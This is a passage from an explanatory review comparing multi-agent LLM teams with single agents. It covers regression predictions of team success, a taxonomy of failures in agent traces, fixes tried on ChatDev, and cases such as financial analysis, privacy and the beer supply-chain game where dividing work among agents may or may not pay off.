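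Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, find the same for automatically designed teams. In tests that included interactive web research, these teams did worse than a vote over one model's answers and cost up to ten times as much. These results don't make voting a good substitute for a team in the beer game, where voting on each order didn't help Long and colleagues' agents.

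### Can anyone predict when a team will win?

Kim and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the success rate from the language model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents and measures of coordination such as turns and messages. On configurations left out of the fit, it explained 37% of the variance, or 41% with a different measure of ability. A version with only ability, number of tools and number of agents explained 36%.

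The coordination measures thus added almost nothing to the prediction. One reason is that each measure has a single value per type of team, which the regression uses for all six benchmarks. A centralised team counts as taking 27.7 turns whether it is planning or reading financial reports, so the measures can't capture how a team's behaviour differs between tasks.

The regression does better at choosing between organisations. It picked the best one for 87% of the configurations left out of the fit. It did worse with three newer models on web research, where it predicted that the hybrid team would win every time:

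| Model | Single agent | Hybrid team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 39% | 48%, centralised and decentralised |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 44% | 50%, decentralised |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 40% | 48%, centralised |

Each result covers only 100 tasks, so GPT-5.2's three-point gain could easily be chance. The Gemini models' 14-point gains are about twice their standard error, although choosing the best of four teams inflates them. Teams evidently can still help with web research when the models are stronger. Kim and colleagues didn't repeat the PlanCraft planning test with these models, so its result still comes only from models up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

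They also propose a rule of thumb that a team stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. The rule fitted 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software repair and command-line work. But the regression term behind it is no longer significant after allowing for there being only six benchmarks (p = 0.105). The result that remains significant (p = 0.004) is that success is higher on tasks where a single agent already does well, which does not establish that teams stop helping there. Office tasks are an exception to the rule, since decentralised teams did slightly better than single agents that already succeeded 63% of the time. Whether a task splits into separate parts seems a better guide to when a team will help than how hard the task is.

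### How designed teams fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied what goes wrong inside teams. They collected 1,642 traces, which are complete records of a team's messages and actions, from seven frameworks for building such teams. Human experts developed the categories from a smaller set of traces and refined the definitions until they agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). A language model then labelled the full collection. The fourteen types of failure fall into three groups:

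| Group | Share of failures | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | 44% | Repeating finished steps, not knowing when to stop, departing from the task |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning, drifting off the task, not asking for clarification |
| Verification | 24% | Checking wrongly, checking incompletely or not at all, stopping too early |

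These shares don't show how many failures a single agent would have avoided, because Cemri and colleagues labelled failures only in teams. A lone agent can also repeat steps or act against its own reasoning, as Gemma2 did in the button game. Withholding information needs at least two agents, but it accounts for less than 1% of the failures, probably because agents in a designed team usually start with the same facts and have little to withhold. It was a central problem in the hidden profile tasks.

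The shares are also less clear-cut than they look, because *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per failure, as causes often interact. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a designer can't tell from a system's plan which of the fourteen types to expect. The evidence is also thin. Only two of the 27 papers on agent failures that Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) review in *Beyond the Leaderboard* deal mainly with coordination between agents.

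Cemri and colleagues tried two fixes on ChatDev, a simulated software company whose agents play roles such as programmer and reviewer. Clearer role descriptions in the prompts raised its success rate by 9.4 percentage points, while adding a step that checks the program against the overall goal raised it by 15.6 points.

### Where several agents earn their cost

Financial analysis is one task a team can do well. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, one agent reads the news and regulatory announcements, a second reads company filings and a third assesses the effect on operations. None has to wait for the others, and the orchestrator combines their findings at the end. Even when a single agent could do equally good work with the same number of tokens, three agents working at once may finish sooner. A team can't save time this way when each step depends on the one before, because the second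 agent can't start until the first has finished.

Another good reason to add an agent is to check the first agent's work. Teams whose members or orchestrator checked the work made 23% fewer factual errors than single agents, while teams whose agents worked independently made about 5% more. A checker that runs on the same model may miss the same errors as the first agent, though, so a program is safer wherever it can test the result.

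Privacy can justify dividing a task among agents even inside one company. An agent that answers customers' messages doesn't need to see the payroll, and it can't reveal payroll data if it never has access to it. The designer accepts some loss of performance in exchange for that protection.

A company that owns all four stages of a beer supply chain has little need for these benefits. With six figures per stage each week, a 25-week game produces only 600 numbers, few enough for one agent to read. The orders also depend on one another, so the work doesn't divide into separate parts. One agent placing all four orders would know every stage's stock and have no reason to work against another stage's interests. It could still overlook stock already on order, and that mistake would affect all four orders at once. Long and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues gave every stage its own agent, so their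 experiments don't show which arrangement would cost less.
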